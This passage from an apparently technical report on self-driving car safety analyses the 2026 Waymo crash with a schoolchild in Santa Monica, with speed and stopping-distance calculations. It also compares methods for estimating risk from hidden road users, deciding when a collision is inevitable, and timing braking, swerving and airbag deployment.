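An alternative scene can reveal the danger only if it contains the missed object. Antonante and colleagues therefore assume that at least one part of the perception system perceives the object correctly. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone had already simulated a case in which this assumption fails temporarily, as a deer crosses the road in front of the car. At first the radar detects the deer but the camera doesn't, so the monitor raises an alarm 7.2 s before the collision, when the car needs only 1.4 s to stop. As the car gets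 closer, the deer leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's. The camera and the lidar both miss it, so their lists of detected objects agree and the monitor reports no problem for a few metres.

Relative scenario risk would not help over those metres either. With no disagreement to work from, the alternative scene is the same as the perceived one, so the lower limit on R is zero. The same is true of a child behind a parked van, whom no sensor could have seen.

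The danger depends on how often sensors fail together. If the camera and the lidar each miss one object in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss one in 10,000. But if the lidar also fails in half of the camera's misses, both miss one in 200. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone point out that two classifiers trained on similar data may give the same wrong label, and comparing them would not reveal the error. They also calculate that their Apollo monitor is guaranteed to identify five simultaneous faults if every test detects every fault it covers, three if a test may pass when everything it compares has failed, and none if a test may pass whenever a fault is present.

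Earlier detections can sometimes replace the missing second sensor. A deer that was on the road a moment ago is probably still there, and the researchers suggest building this into the monitor. How long the car keeps an undetected object in memory then becomes critical. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracking software drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash.

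The latest observation isn't always the best one. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a test with a real car at 10 mph in which a person partly covered a stop sign. The detector was confident about the sign at first, then lost confidence. Uber's software in Tempe gave priority to recent detections, which is risky when a detector can lose confidence in something it first identified correctly.

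A monitor can also try to predict collisions without first identifying what perception missed. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests one such monitor, RiskMonitor, including on collisions with objects that the planner had failed to detect. RiskMonitor rarely ranked these collisions as low as normal driving, but fewer of them than of other collisions reached the top of its ranking, so an alarm threshold set high enough to avoid false alarms would miss more of them. The monitor may be using cues from the rest of the scene, such as other cars slowing down.

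Even an alternative scene that contains the right object doesn't help if the predictor leaves out what that object is about to do. In Tempe, a correct label at the last moment would not have been enough, because Uber's software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously detected that person and labelled them as a pedestrian.

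## A child hidden behind a parked car: Santa Monica, January 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old girl who had been hidden behind other vehicles until a moment before the crash. In Tempe, by contrast, the pedestrian was in view of Uber's sensors for more than five seconds. Waymo says its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. If so, no sensor missed her, and a monitor that compares sensors would have found nothing wrong. The only warning before she emerged was that the car was on a street beside an elementary school at half past eight in the morning.

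### From the drop-off to the crash

The fullest official account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from 3 March. The Waymo car had just let a passenger out on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of the school. Now empty, it turned left into 24th Street and drove north, reaching 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the junction it had just left. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle, on the side facing away from the Waymo car. She then hurried across the street between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it.

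The Suburban, a large SUV, stood between the gap and the approaching Waymo car. The Waymo braked but hit the girl near its front right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost crossed in front of the car. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the regulator's investigation, describes the SUV as double-parked, not queuing. It also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The difference matters for prediction because a double-parked car may be empty, while a line of cars outside a school at drop-off probably contains children about to get out. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that police said the girl crossed away from the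 crosswalk and the guard. Like the pedestrian in Tempe, she was crossing where software would be less likely to predict it.

The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. In *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Damien Newton argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments before the crash. The published facts don't settle whether it was. A car that left the school zone at exactly 15 mph could accelerate gently, at 0.7 m/s², and reach 17 mph within 9 m, leaving 3 m for braking. Newton also writes that the NTSB found no reckless behaviour, but the preliminary report contains no such finding.

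### What two miles an hour would have changed

Waymo is the only source for the impact speed. It reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If severity grows with the square of speed, the 14 mph impact would have been more than five times as severe as the actual one. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted in January that the comparison was hard to verify because Waymo had released no video.

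The claimed advantage in reaction time is smaller than it sounds. If the person and the software brake equally hard, the software only has to start braking about 0.3 s sooner to reduce the impact speed from 14 to 6 mph.

Waymo's figures also allow a rough calculation of how much the approach speed mattered. A car that brakes at a steady rate a over a distance D loses a fixed amount of squared speed:

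v₀² − v₁² = 2aD

Here v₀ is the speed before braking and v₁ the speed at impact. With speeds in mph, v₀² − v₁² = 17² − 6² = 253. With the same deceleration and distance, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if its initial speed had been below √253 = 15.9 mph. From 15 mph, it would have stopped in 225/253 = 89% of the distance. If the brakes delivered 7.6 m/s², the car braked for 3.3 m before impact, and from 15 mph it would have stopped less than 40 cm short of the girl.

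Two of the simplifications make the threshold too low. The impact speed was "under" 6 mph, so the square of the car's speed fell by slightly more than 253. A slower car also travels less far before its brakes take hold, which leaves it more room to stop. Allowing for this raises the threshold to a little over 16 mph.

A bigger assumption is that the slower car would have been at the same spot when the girl appeared. A car that had held 15 mph since the end of the slower zone would have been about a metre further back. That would have given the car more room to stop and the girl more time to get clear, and she needed only a few tenths of a second more. But a slower car might also meet a child whom a faster car would already have passed, and a car doing 30 mph might have been past the gap before this girl reached it. Judging which speed is safer therefore requires considering every moment at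 which a child might run out, not just the one in this crash.

Once the girl was visible, the ego vehicle could do little except make the impact milder. The queue was on its left and she was running to its right, so it had no obvious way to steer around her. On Waymo's figures, no manoeuvre could have removed the risk at that stage, and better prediction of her path would not have helped. Driving more slowly a second or two earlier could have removed the risk.

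### Was 17 mph careful?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's comparison starts too late. He likens it to NIEON, Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Like most models of a careful driver, NIEON covers only the last-second reaction, not any earlier caution. Koopman writes that a child stepping out between stopped cars is an ordinary event at school dropoff. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that a careful driver might have taken another route. Waymo's account of the crash includes no figure from its newer ReD model, which allows for early caution.

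Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco partly defends the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He says that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many drivers in school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder. Riggs and Koopman can both be right, because Riggs compares the car with how people actually drive and Koopman with how they should drive.

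Koopman contrasts the careful driver with a robot that holds the posted limit and brakes only when a collision is imminent. The Waymo car doesn't quite fit that description, because it was traveling at 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit. It may have been limiting its speed because of the school, or it may still have been accelerating after its turn, in which case it would have passed the next gap faster. Waymo could settle this by publishing the planner's target speed.

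NHTSA's investigation, opened on 28 January, covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of software. The agency is examining whether the car used appropriate caution, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. It will also examine how the software is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up, including whether it obeys speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating separately to determine the probable cause and plans to issue safety recommendations.

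Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report from 9 November, mentions the NHTSA investigation but no outcome. The report is mainly about a separate inquiry into whether an earlier recall stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses illegally.

### Estimating the risk from an empty gap

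A car that is to slow down before a child appears needs a risk estimate for someone it has not detected and who probably isn't there. Methods for this differ in detail but share four steps:

1. Find the hidden regions. The software traces lines outwards from its sensors. Where a line meets an obstacle, whatever the map shows behind that obstacle is out of view.
2. Place possible actors there, such as a car in a hidden lane or a child between two stopped vehicles, each with a position and a speed.
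3. Predict how they could move, either by covering everything they are physically able to do or by generating a set of likely trajectories.
4. Choose a speed that leaves room to stop, or at least makes a collision unlikely and mild.

For a gap like the one in 24th Street, the last step needs little more than school physics. Let the ego vehicle approach at speed v, react after τ = 0.2 s and then brake at a = 7.6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

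s = vτ + v²/(2a)

Suppose a child appears when the car is still a distance d from the line along which she runs. If d is greater than s, the car stops in time. If it is smaller, the car reaches her line at a speed w given by

w² = 2a(s − d)

Whether the car hits her also depends on where she is by then. In this calculation, she is assumed to run at 3 m/s without stopping, starting 1 m from the car's path, and has to cross the car's full width of 1.9 m. If the car is very close when she appears, its front passes before she reaches its path, though she may then run into its side, which the calculation leaves out. If the car is further away, she may get clear before it arrives.

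These invented values fit the crash quite well. With them, a car travelling at 17 mph that detects the child 4.8 m away hits her at 6 mph, when she is 1.5 m across its front. That is close to the right headlight, where the NTSB places the impact.

The table repeats the calculation for other speeds. The last column gives the risk, calculated by adding up w², a measure of severity, over all the moments at which the child might appear, treating every moment as equally likely. The risk is scaled to equal 1 at 17 mph.

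| Approach speed | Stopping distance | Car hits her if she appears at | Highest impact speed | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10.5 m | 3.7 to 8.6 m | 23 mph | 3.6 |
| 17 mph | 5.3 m | 2.5 to 5.1 m | 15 mph | 1 |
| 15 mph | 4.3 m | 2.2 to 4.2 m | 13 mph | 0.64 |
| 10 mph | 2.2 m | 1.4 to 2.2 m | 8 mph | 0.13 |
| 5 mph | 0.8 m | 0.7 to 0.8 m | 3 mph | 0.004 |

The risks in the table include the extra time a slower car spends near the gap. Even so, slowing from 17 to 15 mph cuts the risk by about a third, and slowing to 10 mph cuts it by 87%. These figures are a better argument for a lower speed than the reconstruction of the crash, because they don't depend on when the girl began to run.

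Passing further from the queue also reduces the risk. If the car at 17 mph passes half a metre further to the right, the child takes longer to reach the car's path, and the relative risk falls from 1 to 0.43. The car's sensors can also see further into the gap from there. On a street with parked cars on both sides, though, moving away from one row brings the car closer to the other.

Another way to reduce the risk is to make the hidden region smaller. A school surveillance camera recorded the queue in 24th Street, and the NTSB used the footage. CoSel, the planner that also receives detections from roadside sensors, could in principle use such a view while driving. Prediction cannot reduce the risk from a hidden child if it relies only on the car's own sensors, but a roadside sensor might detect the child.

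### A risk map trained on invented cars

Calculating every gap separately becomes slow at a busy junction with many hidden lanes. In May 2026, Jia, Su and colleagues published *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, which instead trains a neural network to estimate the risk directly from the map and the boundaries of what the car can see.

Recordings contain few dangerous encounters with hidden road users, so the researchers create their own. They start from 1,000 scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, and place extra vehicles at random positions and speeds in lanes that the ego vehicle can't see. A diffusion model then generates these vehicles' movements by turning random noise into plausible trajectories step by step. The researchers steer the model towards trajectories that come close to other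 road users but stay on the road.

From the resulting traffic they compute two kinds of risk for every half-metre square of the map. Flow risk is high where many predicted trajectories pass. Collision risk is high where one of them comes within a set distance of the ego vehicle's path at the same moment. The total is a weighted sum:

R = α R_flow + β R_collision

The network learns to reproduce R at 20 points along the ego vehicle's path, so it doesn't need to generate hidden vehicles while driving. One estimate takes 6.67 ms on a powerful desktop graphics card, a small part of the 0.1 s that a planner typically has. The planner then adds a penalty of R·v² to each point on its path, which discourages driving fast where the risk is high. This penalty would be too mild for the gap in the table, where slowing from 17 to 10 mph cuts v² by 65% but the risk by 87%.

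Jia and colleagues compared five planners on 100 other recorded scenes in which hidden road users come into conflict with the ego vehicle. The planners controlled only the ego vehicle's speed along a fixed path. One of the rival planners predicts trajectories for hidden vehicles, and another calculates how far they could travel and sets a speed limit accordingly. Each frame lasts a tenth of a second.

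| Planner | Shortest time to collision | Average time to collision | Frames with less than 3 s | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden vehicles | 3.59 s | 7.59 s | 16.3 | 1.38 |
| Predicts hidden trajectories | 4.32 s | 13.16 s | 14.4 | 1.24 |
| Speed limit from possible movements | 4.37 s | 9.09 s | 10.6 | 0.30 |
| Risk map, recorded traffic only | 4.91 s | 11.57 s | 10.0 | 0.71 |
| Risk map, with invented vehicles | 7.72 s | 35.14 s | 5.4 | 0.68 |

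The invented vehicles account for much of the improvement. The risk map raises the shortest time to collision by 4.1 s with them and 1.3 s without them, compared with the planner that ignores hidden vehicles.

It is less clear how much safer the car would be. Time to collision rises when the ego vehicle slows down and can be very long when it has nearly stopped, which may explain why the average reaches 35 s in scenes that last only 8 s. The researchers don't report how far the cars got or how much time they lost. They suggest that the planner with the speed limit scores much better on risk because it drives conservatively, but conservative driving might also partly explain their own planner's long times to collision. In addition, the other road users followed fixed trajectories and couldn't react to the ego vehicle.

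The risk map would probably not have helped on 24th Street, because Jia and colleagues place hidden vehicles in lanes but do not place hidden pedestrians between stopped cars. If the software adds only vehicles in step 2, it treats the gap behind the Suburban as empty, however well the other steps work. To account for a hidden child, it needs a separate set of starting points, along kerbs and between vehicles, and a different model of movement.

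### A runner behind every parked car

The usual objection to hypothetical actors is that a car that accounts for them can't drive. The table of approach speeds supports this for a planner that must be certain of avoiding a collision. Even at 5 mph, the car hits a child who appears 0.7 m ahead, so the only safe speed is zero, and a city street can have a hundred such gaps. Jia and colleagues make a milder form of this criticism, saying that methods covering every possible movement of a hidden actor often overestimate the risk and make the car drive too conservatively.

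The objection is right that a planner can't be certain, but it can use odds instead. Few gaps between parked cars hide someone about to run out, and those few are more common at some times and places than others. Koopman's criticism depends on this variation, since he doesn't ask for the same caution on an empty street at midnight. He applies the same reasoning to a Zoox robotaxi that struck an opening car door on 17 January 2026. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have slowed or moved over because someone had just parked or was still sitting in the car.

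The same calculation shows how the car's speed would depend on the odds of a child running out. Suppose a planner accepts the risk of passing a gap at 25 mph at a quiet time of day. If a child is ten times as likely to run out at drop-off, the car has to slow to about 13 mph to keep the risk the same, or to about 7.5 mph if a child is a hundred times as likely. Each tenfold increase roughly halves the speed, so even a very large increase doesn't bring traffic to a halt.

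Slowing down also adds little delay if the car does it only for short stretches. Passing a queue of five vehicles, about 35 m long, takes 3 s at 25 mph, 6 s at 13 mph and 10 s at 7.5 mph. On a street lined with parked vehicles, a car that always passed them at 7.5 mph would take five minutes to cover a kilometre instead of a minute and a half, and other drivers would start overtaking it.

The risk map of Jia and colleagues doesn't provide these odds. Their invented vehicles raise the number of interacting road users per scene from 25 to 37, and the steering makes them more dangerous than real ones. The network therefore learns where a hidden vehicle would be a threat, but not how often one is there. The researchers also rescale the risk to run from 0 to 1, partly to even out differences in traffic density, so a value of 0.5 isn't a 50% probability. A planner would have to combine the map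 with an estimate of how likely hidden road users are at that place and hour.

Such estimates are hard to get from crashes because crashes are rare. But a fleet's cars pass thousands of gaps between parked cars every day, and they could record how often a person steps out of one, including people who stop or have plenty of time to cross. The counts would differ by street and hour, and would probably peak outside schools at drop-off. They would still need checking, because few of the people who step out run, and a child behaves differently from an adult returning to a parked car.

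Some evidence of the risk in Santa Monica did not depend on statistics. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, and NHTSA reports other children and a crossing guard in the area. The 15 mph limit reflects a crude estimate of the risk, but it ended 12 m before the crash site, while the queue of cars continued. Software that recognises a school queue could keep to the lower speed until it has passed the last car.

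## Deciding that a crash can no longer be avoided

In one set of the iPrism simulations, a vehicle drove into the back of the ego vehicle in 770 of 1,000 runs, and accelerating away prevented only 282 of those crashes. Braking would have made the impact harder. Cui and colleagues say that in many of the other 488 crashes, the following vehicle was too fast for the ego vehicle to avoid it "with acceleration as the only option". They left out lane changes because the controller's steering might have conflicted with the driving program's. Some of the 488 crashes may therefore have been avoidable by steering.

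The escape-route score could help to settle this, because it includes steering and reaches 1 when no route is left. Cui and colleagues report that it consistently reached 1 in crashes, but not how long before impact. In rear-end crashes, it rose above zero an average of only 1.2 s before impact. A score of zero means that other vehicles block none of the ego vehicle's paths, so just before that rise the ego vehicle could still have moved out of the way, unless the score's horizon was too short to include the impact.

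### When no control works

In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one from which the vehicle will hit something whatever it does. Let u be a control, meaning a complete schedule of steering, braking and accelerating from now on, and let C(u) be the set of states from which u ends in a crash. The inevitable collision states are those that lie in C(u) for every possible u:

ICS = ⋂ C(u), taken over all u

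There are infinitely many controls, so software usually tests a selection. Leaving out a control can only make this intersection larger, so a car that tests a dozen manoeuvres will classify some avoidable crashes as unavoidable. This error makes a planner that uses the set to avoid dangerous states a little too cautious, but it is dangerous in a system that fires an airbag.

To be sure that a crash is inevitable, the software has to overestimate where the car could go. It can calculate a region that contains everywhere the car could reach, then remove the parts that other vehicles will occupy. If nothing is left, the car can't avoid a crash. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind by Söntges, Koschi and Althoff. It also describes a method by Brännström and colleagues that treats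 the car as a rectangle, works out which steering, braking and accelerating manoeuvres could still avoid a crash, and brakes when there are none.

A limited horizon causes the opposite error, because a path that is clear for three seconds may end at a wall in the fourth. The result also depends on the predicted behavior of other actors. A crash that is inevitable if the car in front holds its speed may be avoidable if that car accelerates.

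### Car B, five metres ahead

Consider a harder version of the running example. The ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², which this example assumes it can do instantly. Car B, at 10 m/s, has just finished cutting in and is 5 m ahead. To avoid contact by braking, the ego vehicle would have to lose the 10 m/s difference within those 5 m, which requires

a = v²/(2d) = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m/s²

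That is more than its brakes can deliver. With full braking, the cars touch when 5 = 10t − 4t², which is after 0.69 s. By then the closing speed has fallen from 10 to 4.5 m/s.

The running example assumes that a lane change takes 1.5 s, but an emergency swerve that only has to clear B can be quicker. To miss B, the ego vehicle has to be 1.9 m to one side by the time it reaches B's rear. Even if its tyres could immediately accelerate it sideways at 8 m/s², which is a generous assumption, moving 1.9 m would take 0.69 s. A car that uses all its grip for steering can't brake, so it would reach B after 0.5 s, having moved only 1 m sideways. Splitting the grip between braking and steering doesn't work either. If B holds its speed, this is an inevitable collision state.

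The crash is only just unavoidable, however. If B accelerates at 2.5 m/s² while the ego vehicle brakes fully, the cars miss each other by about 24 cm. If B is only partly in the lane and overlaps the ego vehicle's path by 0.9 m, a swerve to the right takes 0.47 s and just avoids the crash, provided there is room on that side. A small error in B's predicted speed or measured position can therefore change the conclusion.

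The crash was also avoidable earlier, when B began to change lanes. If the lane change took 1.5 s and the ego vehicle held its speed throughout, the gap at that point was 20 m, and steady braking at 2.5 m/s² from then on would have prevented the crash.

### A safe distance, and who broke it

The physical test starts from the present state and ignores how the car got there. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, instead asks whether each driver kept a safe distance. For two cars in the same lane, it assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car may go on accelerating during its response time and then has to brake at some guaranteed minimum rate. The gap has to cover the difference between their stopping distances:

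d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a is the highest acceleration during it. The rear car brakes at b or harder, and the front car at no more than B. If d is negative, the required distance is zero.

Whoever applies the formula chooses these parameters. With ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance in the harder example is 48 m. If the ego vehicle can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance falls to 32 m. Car B cut in far closer than either distance, so its driver is responsible for the danger.

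B's driver is also responsible in the original example, where the formula requires 27 m and B cut in from 12 m ahead. But there the ego vehicle can avoid the crash by braking at 1 m/s². Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has a further rule for such cases, that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

A crash can also be unavoidable and still be the ego vehicle's fault. Suppose the ego vehicle follows B with a gap of 5 m, both at 60 km/h, and B brakes at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle travels 1.7 m further for every 0.1 s it delays braking, so after 0.3 s braking can no longer prevent the crash. The ego vehicle is to blame because it should have been at least 22 m behind.

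### The careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to a United Nations treaty record (2020). The original text covered speeds up to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) documents the amendments that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes, so the regulation now covers the speeds in the harder example.

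The first of its two driver models, described at the start of this report, would crash here, so the crash is unpreventable by this standard. B leaves the middle of its lane 0.16 s after it begins to move. The model driver then needs 1.15 s to perceive the risk and reach the brake, so braking begins 1.3 s after B begins to move, when the gap is 6.9 m. The brakes take 0.6 s to build up to 7.6 m/s², and the driver hits B at about 6 m/s.

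An automated car with the same brakes avoids the collision if it starts braking within about 1 s of B's first movement. If it reacts after half a second, steady braking at 3.3 m/s² is enough. The regulation's general clause, which requires the system to avoid any collision it safely can, would still apply to that car.

| Situation | Can the ego vehicle avoid the crash by braking? | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | UN Regulation No. 157 |
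|---|---|---|---|
| Ego at 15 m/s, B starts to cut in 12 m ahead | Yes, if it starts within 1.8 s | B is too close | The model driver avoids B |
| Ego at 20 m/s, B starts to cut in 20 m ahead | Yes, if it starts within about 1 s | B is too close | The model driver hits B |
| Both at 60 km/h, B brakes hard 5 m ahead | Only if it starts within 0.3 s | The ego vehicle is too close | The ego vehicle is too close |

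The last entry comes from the original United Nations text, which sets a minimum following distance of 26.7 m at 60 km/h. That text also forbids the car to cross a lane marking during an emergency manoeuvre. If swerving into an empty neighbouring lane is the only way to prevent a crash, the car can physically avoid the crash but is not legally allowed to do so.

The driver models can only brake, and they start braking at different times. Olleja and colleagues found that the first model started braking a median of 0.5 s later than the real drivers in the near-crashes, and the second 0.7 s earlier. In 14 of the 38 cases, the cars would have missed each other even if nobody had reacted, so the first model's three crashes came from only 24 cases that needed a reaction. In all three, the other car moved sideways fast, and the model's reaction time doesn't shorten when a situation is more urgent.

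The second model had no crashes, but it once braked for a vehicle two lanes away. If a regulator uses this model as the benchmark, an automated car may fail for a crash that no careful person would have prevented. If the first model is the benchmark, a car can pass even though it crashes in situations where ordinary drivers did not.

Neither model represents the kind of early caution that could have prevented the Santa Monica crash.

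### Two seconds and five metres

Developers who test driving software in simulation need to know which crashes reveal a fault in it. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use two language models to write scenarios in which other vehicles cause a crash, and sort the crashes with a simple rule. A crash is avoidable if, at any sampled instant in the last 2 s, the ego vehicle had

- at least 5 m of space to the side, or
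- a clear distance ahead greater than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m, where v is its own speed in m/s.

When CARLA's built-in driving program drove at 60 mph, the rule labelled 40% of the crashes avoidable, compared with 80% at 48 mph. The rule's stopping distance is 57 m at 60 mph and 37 m at 48 mph, which probably explains part of the difference.

The distance condition treats the vehicle ahead as parked, because it uses the ego vehicle's speed instead of the closing speed. For the original car B, it requires a gap of 18.8 m, but two seconds before contact the gap is 10 m. The condition therefore fails, even though braking at 1.3 m/s² would prevent the crash.

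In the harder example, the answer depends on what counts as "clear distance ahead". The two seconds before contact begin just as B starts to move. If B counts as ahead from that moment, the clear distance is 20 m, less than the 32 m the rule requires, so the crash is unavoidable. If B counts only once it is in the lane, the road was clear at first and the crash is avoidable. The condition about space to the side has the reverse fault, since it doesn't check whether the car had time to use that space.

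Ghazal and colleagues say that they chose the thresholds themselves and that the rule is no substitute for a reachability analysis. The rule would be far too crude for a moving car, but when it is used to sort simulated crashes, an error mostly wastes a developer's time. Errors also influence which scenarios their language models write next, because the models receive the labels and have instructions to prefer avoidable crashes.

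### What braking can still do

A car that classifies a crash as unavoidable should normally brake as hard as it can. In the harder example, full braking cuts the closing speed by 55%. If severity grows with the square of closing speed, the impact is 80% less severe.

Some automatic braking systems have deliberately waited until a crash was unavoidable. Pan and colleagues describe one by Kaempchen and colleagues that brakes only once no physically possible trajectory avoids the collision. Such a system rarely interrupts a driver who was about to steer clear, but it brakes too late to prevent the crash.

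Pan and colleagues developed a backup system with its own lidar that can stop the car when the main software has missed something. They tested its braking rule in 400,000 simulated encounters at up to 30 km/h. They call a crash unavoidable if it happens even when the car brakes at the earliest moment it could have reacted.

| | Vehicle ahead brakes | Pedestrian-sized object crosses |
|---|---|---|
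| Encounters | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Crashes if nobody brakes | 199,982 | 128,503 |
| Of these, unavoidable | 59,690 | 93,840 |
| Avoidable crashes in which the system braked | 99.95% | 75.8% |
| False alarms when no crash was coming | 4 of 18 | 799 of 71,497 |

The large numbers of unavoidable crashes result from how the simulation begins. Some encounters start with the ego vehicle half a metre behind another car. In the crossings, the system can't detect the object until part of it is already in the ego vehicle's path. A different self-driving car might have kept a longer gap or detected a pedestrian on the kerb.

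Pan and colleagues leave the unavoidable crashes out of the system's success rate, which makes sense for measuring prevention. But their figures imply that the system braked in only about 12,400 of the 93,840 unavoidable crossing crashes, or 13%. In some of the others, the object may have appeared too close for any response. In the rest, earlier braking could have made the impact milder, but the success rate doesn't measure that.

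Road geometry can also make a crash unavoidable by delaying detection. The team simulated a car driving around tight bends with an obstacle at the outer edge of its path. A monitor that checked a simple parallelogram in front of the car detected every obstacle, but too late to prevent a collision in 36% of trials. When the monitor instead checked the area that the car's body would sweep through, there were no collisions.

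### Steering around the crash, or into a milder one

Braking at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which grows with the square of the closing speed v. A swerve that takes time T needs a distance of vT, which grows only in proportion to v. The two distances are equal at v = 2aT, which is 11 m/s for braking at 8 m/s² and the ideal swerve of 0.69 s. At higher closing speeds, such a car can still steer around an obstacle when it is too late to stop, if there is space beside it.

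Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a truck that pulls out at a T-junction and blocks the road. The ego vehicle approached at 30 to 72 km/h, 0.25 to 2.95 s from collision. On a dry road, emergency braking avoided 45% of the crashes, and steering manoeuvres, including controlled drifts, avoided 81%. The average impact speed, counting avoided crashes as zero, fell from 18.9 km/h to about 9 km/h. With 0.7 s or less to collision, no strategy avoided more than 27% of the crashes.

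Part of this advantage may come from a weak baseline. By the researchers' formula, a car on a dry road can stop if its time to collision exceeds v/(2μg), where v is the car's speed, μ is the friction of the road and g is gravity. At 72 km/h that is 1.0 s. Braking should therefore have prevented every crash that was more than 1.3 s away, but in the simulations it prevented only 87% of them. The researchers also did not vary oncoming traffic, which they list as one of the hazards of a late swerve.

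The researchers classify 18.2% of the situations as "not mitigatable" because their planner found neither a way out nor a manoeuvre that would reduce the harm. The planner searches by growing a tree of randomly chosen movements, so it can miss a narrow path. To rule this out, they checked that the car could not have stopped in any of these situations, but they did not check whether it could have steered out of some of them.

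The label also understates how often harm can be reduced. In a separate comparison, drifting reduced the severity in 92% of the same situations. Only about 82% of them fall outside the "not mitigatable" group, so drifting must have reduced the severity in more than half of that group.

When contact is certain, the planner tries to make it milder, for example by turning a head-on impact into a glancing one. To do this, it must compare the possible collisions as well as detect that one will happen. In the harder example, braking leaves 20% of the original severity. Swerving without braking leaves none if it succeeds and, in a simple calculation, all of it if it fails, so swerving is better only if its chance of success is above 80%. Even a chance above 80% is not enough if the swerve could take the car into a cyclist's path, because that would shift the risk to someone who was not in danger.

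### Belts and airbags before contact

Jha and colleagues proposed deploying airbags when the risk is irreducible, which in the harder example would mean no manoeuvre can prevent contact. The ego vehicle has at least half a second to prepare, and an airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second. Conventional airbags, however, deploy only after sensors register the impact, because contact confirms the crash and shows how violent it is.

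A prediction has to provide both pieces of information. If the two cars have equal mass and stay together after the impact, each one's speed changes by half the closing speed, which is 5 m/s (11 mph) without braking and 2.2 m/s (5 mph) with full braking. Front airbags in the United States are generally meant for crashes at least as hard as driving into a solid wall at 8 to 14 mph. Software that fired the airbag as soon as it judged the crash unavoidable could fire it even though the car's own braking was about to make the impact mild.

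Tightening a seat belt with an electric motor involves less risk than firing an explosive belt tensioner or an airbag, because the motor can release the belt again. An explosive tensioner works only once, and a needless airbag deployment can injure the driver and block their view. Mercedes-Benz has sold cars with motorized belt tightening since 2002. Tightening removes slack, so the belt begins to slow the occupant sooner after impact, and it holds them in the seat during emergency braking.

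The software therefore shouldn't use one threshold for all these measures. If a measure prevents harm H when the crash happens and causes harm h when it doesn't, it is worthwhile when the probability of a crash exceeds

p = h/(h + H)

If tightening the belts prevents 100 times as much harm in a crash as it causes in a false alarm, the car should tighten them whenever the probability of a crash is above about 1%. If a needless airbag does as much harm as a useful one prevents, the threshold for firing it is 50%. These ratios are invented, but they show why it can be reasonable to tighten the belts even when the car will probably avoid the crash.

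### When the verdict is wrong

False alarms are a bigger problem on the road than in the simulations. Excluding unavoidable crashes, 97% of the system's braking commands in the crossing test came before a real collision, but most of the encounters in that test were collisions. Suppose that on real streets one crossing in 10,000 would end in an avoidable crash. At the test's rates, in a million crossings the system would brake for 76 of the 100 crashes and raise about 11,000 false alarms. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because many of the harmless crossings in the test were near misses. To limit false alarms, Pan and colleagues made the system hard to trigger, and they accept that it misses almost a quarter of the avoidable crossing crashes.

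A needless evasive manoeuvre can do more harm than needless braking. Arab and colleagues say its possible results include loss of control and a collision from behind. They also warn against ending a necessary manoeuvre before the car has cleared the obstacle.

The opposite mistake is to decide too early that a crash is unavoidable. In the harder example, the software might do this and turn the car to take the impact at a better angle. If B then accelerates at 2.5 m/s², full braking in a straight line would have avoided contact. Turning uses grip that would otherwise be available for braking, so acting on the prediction helps cause the crash.

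Arab and colleagues' design could make such a mistake permanent. If an evasive manoeuvre times out or fails, the software enters a fallback state, and the only transition they list from that state is to the post-crash response, such as calling the emergency services. A safer design would keep searching for an escape route until contact. Full braking suits this approach because it reduces the harm if the crash happens and gives the car more time if the prediction about B was wrong.

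## Risk estimates in driving systems trained end to end

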